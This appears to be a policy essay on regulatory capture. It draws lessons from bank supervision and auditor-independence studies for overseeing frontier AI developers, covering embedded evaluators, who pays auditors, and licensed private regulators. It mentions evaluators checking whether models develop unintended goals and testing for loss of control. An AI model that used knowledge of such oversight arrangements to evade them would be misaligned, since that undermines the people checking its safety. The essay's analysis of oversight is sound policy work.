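In his 2009 report, Beim urged the New York Fed to find expert examiners who were not afraid to speak up. In 2011 the bank reorganised its supervision staff and recruited specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it fired after seven months. A judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether the New York Fed had punished her for dissent. In November 2014, the day before Beim testified to the Senate, the Federal Reserve's board ordered a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached senior officials.

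A larger change moved decisions away from the examiners. From 2010 a committee led from Washington coordinated the supervision of the largest banks, and regular stress tests measured how they would all cope with the same hypothetical recession. An examiner who had come to trust her bank could now do little to protect it, because the Fed compared the banks using its own models. In 2014 the Fed rejected Citigroup's capital plan, which stopped a powerful bank from raising its dividend. It is unclear how much the new structure contributed, since public anger and a new law were also pushing supervisors to be stricter.

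Baxter recommends rotating supervisors between firms, but moving staff can lose knowledge, as the "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan illustrates. The Fed's inspector general reported in 2014 that a team had recommended in 2009 a full examination of the office later responsible for the trades. The New York Fed never carried it out, and its supervisors lost some of their knowledge of the bank in a 2011 reorganisation. The inspector general could not say whether the examination would have prevented the losses.

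There is better evidence on alternating agencies than on alternating individual examiners. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) could compare how the two judged the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often, and bank failures were more common where state supervisors were more lenient. The paper found no sign that state supervisors were lenient in the hope of jobs, and gave more weight to concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources. Alternating supervisors can therefore reveal differences in standards that nobody would notice if one agency did all the work.

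Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. The bank's assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021, and supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable it had become. But they had identified some of its problems, and 31 of their findings were still unresolved when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

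Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting. No written policy required this, but they had picked it up from internal discussions and from how others behaved. This resembles the double standard in the fourth diagnostic question, but staff did not attribute it to friendships with bankers. The reviewers traced it to a change in the Fed's supervision policy, which followed a 2018 law that relaxed the rules for banks of this size. Rotating the examiners would have done little to reduce pressure from their own leaders.

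In the review, the Fed was also judging itself. Michael Barr, who led it, favoured stricter rules, and another governor, Michelle Bowman, called for an independent inquiry. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, separately found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate their concerns.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would have the same access as employees. They could check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine during training whether a model was developing the goals its makers intended, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the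 same.

Like the resident examiners who worked inside banks, the evaluators would spend their days with people who have similar training, higher pay and more prestige. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors were already speaking at the same events as people from the industry and that some indirect influence was probably happening.

An embedded evaluator also has less power than a bank examiner. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can penalise the bank. An evaluator is there because the developer made a voluntary promise that no law obliges it to keep. An unfavourable report could also be very expensive for the developer. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

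But many evaluators probably chose the work because they worry about AI, whereas people rarely joined the main bank regulators to protect consumers. Evaluators' organisations also need a reputation for independence. Evaluators with access to a developer's records can find omissions that officials cannot see from outside. In the earlier example of a developer that ran five tests and reported two, an evaluator who could read the test logs would find the three missing results.

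To keep this advantage, an evaluation organisation could separate the people who collect evidence from those who judge it. Its staff inside the developer would record every test, including abandoned ones, and colleagues who had never met the developer's staff would write the conclusions. The inside staff could serve overlapping terms so that newcomers learned from their predecessors. A cooling-off period would stop inside staff from moving straight into jobs at the developer.

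Other safeguards would need the developer's agreement or a law. Evaluators should be able to send serious findings to a government body without the developer's approval, and to publish them after removing details that would help an attacker. A developer that wants to remove an evaluator should have to justify it to an outside body, such as CAISI or UK AISI.

Even with these safeguards, an evaluator could not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that avoiding loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could have pressed harder than they did, but an embedded evaluator might press as hard as she could and the company could still release the model.

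### Who pays the auditor?

Auditors reported more honestly in an experiment in which the firms they audited did not choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state's regulator to change this system for a random selection of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

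The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. AI is also harder to audit than a chimney, because two competent evaluators may disagree about how to test for loss of control. Even so, it is much stronger evidence than anything available on cooling-off periods or contrarians. The table compares it with three other arrangements:

| Checker | Who pays? | Who chooses? | Who can dismiss? |
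|---|---|---|---|
| Resident bank examiner | The agency | The agency | The agency |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Licensed private regulator | The company it regulates | That company, from a licensed list | That company can switch, and the government can withdraw the licence |
| Auditor in the Gujarat experiment | A central fund | Random assignment | Not the plant |

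*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes licensed private regulators. Governments would set required outcomes, such as a low accident rate, and companies would have to buy oversight from a private regulator that the government licenses and audits. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better oversight methods than a government could develop alone. Clark is Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so his employer could be a customer of such a regulator.

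Companies may prefer the most lenient regulator on the list, as some banks did when the Office of Thrift Supervision competed for their fees. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge each private regulator by its results. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraudulent payments, because a lax regulator would soon have worse results than its rivals. It would work badly for loss of control over AI, because every regulator might have a perfect record until the first disaster.

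California's SB 813, which OpenAI and Anthropic backed, has a similar structure. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have helped developers of certified models defend against injury lawsuits. Developers could have chosen among the approved bodies, so the attorney general would have had to be willing to remove lenient ones. The legal protection would have made a lenient certificate more valuable to a developer and more harmful to the public.

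Both companies also backed another California bill, AB 1405, which as introduced would have made auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register would help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but it would do less to keep an honest auditor independent when they need the client's next contract.

Anthropic also backed SB 315 in Illinois, which The Decoder groups with the transparency laws of California and New York. Amodei has since said that such laws are not enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could worsen the other dangers. The effect of compulsory testing would depend heavily on who hires the testers. If legislators let developers hire them, they would recreate the system that failed in Gujarat.

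Legislators could borrow some protections from American company law. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required a committee of independent directors, not the executives, to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. It also created a public body to inspect auditors and made senior executives personally certify the accounts. Baxter, then a bank executive, recalls that he and his colleagues paid much closer attention to financial reports once they were personally liable for them. A similar rule could make an AI company's chief executive certify that a safety report included every relevant test.

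### Recommendations for AI policy

Wei et al. and Birhane et al. both want more transparency and a stronger civil society, but they differ on how close officials should be to the industry. Wei et al. emphasize building expertise in government and funding auditors and researchers independently. They also want groups outside the industry to take part before legislators draft a bill, because the first draft determines much of what follows.

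Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected less from narrower measures. Most doubted that disclosure alone would limit the industry's influence, although one had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts to officials as far as possible. Another said government ethics offices often did not know enough about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest. Training those offices would be cheap. Many thought targeted measures against cultural capture were largely hopeless, though one suggested making officials more aware of it so they could guard against it. Wei and colleagues also mention Kwak's idea of recruiting officials from more varied backgrounds.

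Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco industry. They favour a separation of public and private interests, binding rules for contacts between officials and companies, declarations of conflicts of interest, and independent audits. Where companies already have great influence over government, they doubt that officials will adopt such rules on their own and recommend public campaigns to press for them.

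The study of news articles was not designed to show which of these measures would work. Tobacco is also an imperfect model, because health officials could prove that smoking kills without the companies' help and so lost little by keeping their distance. By contrast, officials who refused to deal with AI developers could not test unreleased models. Governments could still set strict rules for policy meetings if testers kept their access to the models.

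### What distance costs

Pagliari calls it a paradox that financial regulators need the same closeness to firms that exposes them to capture. Baxter concludes that some degree of capture is inevitable and may even be desirable. Closeness can also help officials. UK AISI, for example, could publish unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra because it had tested the model before release with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

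A simple calculation shows how much loss of independence might be worth accepting. Suppose an outside evaluator would find 30 per cent of a developer's serious problems and report 95 per cent of those she found. An embedded evaluator would find 80 per cent but, because she likes her hosts, report only 60 per cent. The share of problems that officials hear about is:

outside: 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5 per cent

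embedded: 0.80 × 0.60 = 48 per cent

With these invented figures, officials would learn more from the embedded evaluator as long as she reported at least about 36 per cent of the problems she found. If colleagues outside the company reviewed her evidence and raised her reporting rate to 85 per cent, officials would hear about 68 per cent of all the problems.

The calculation leaves out false reassurance. Officials may stay cautious about a company that nobody has looked inside, but take an embedded evaluator's silence as good news. The evaluator in the example finds 32 per cent of the problems and says nothing about them, so her silence could mislead officials badly. They could protect themselves by asking her to report regularly on what she has examined, even when she has found nothing wrong.

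Governments can also reduce what regulators lose by keeping their distance from developers if they build knowledge that does not depend on developers' goodwill, for example by buying their own computing capacity and relaxing hiring rules that keep out technical experts. They cannot buy access to a closed model, though, and a public laboratory would probably recruit many of its staff from the same companies and universities as the developers. Those recruits would have friends in the industry, and some would return to it.
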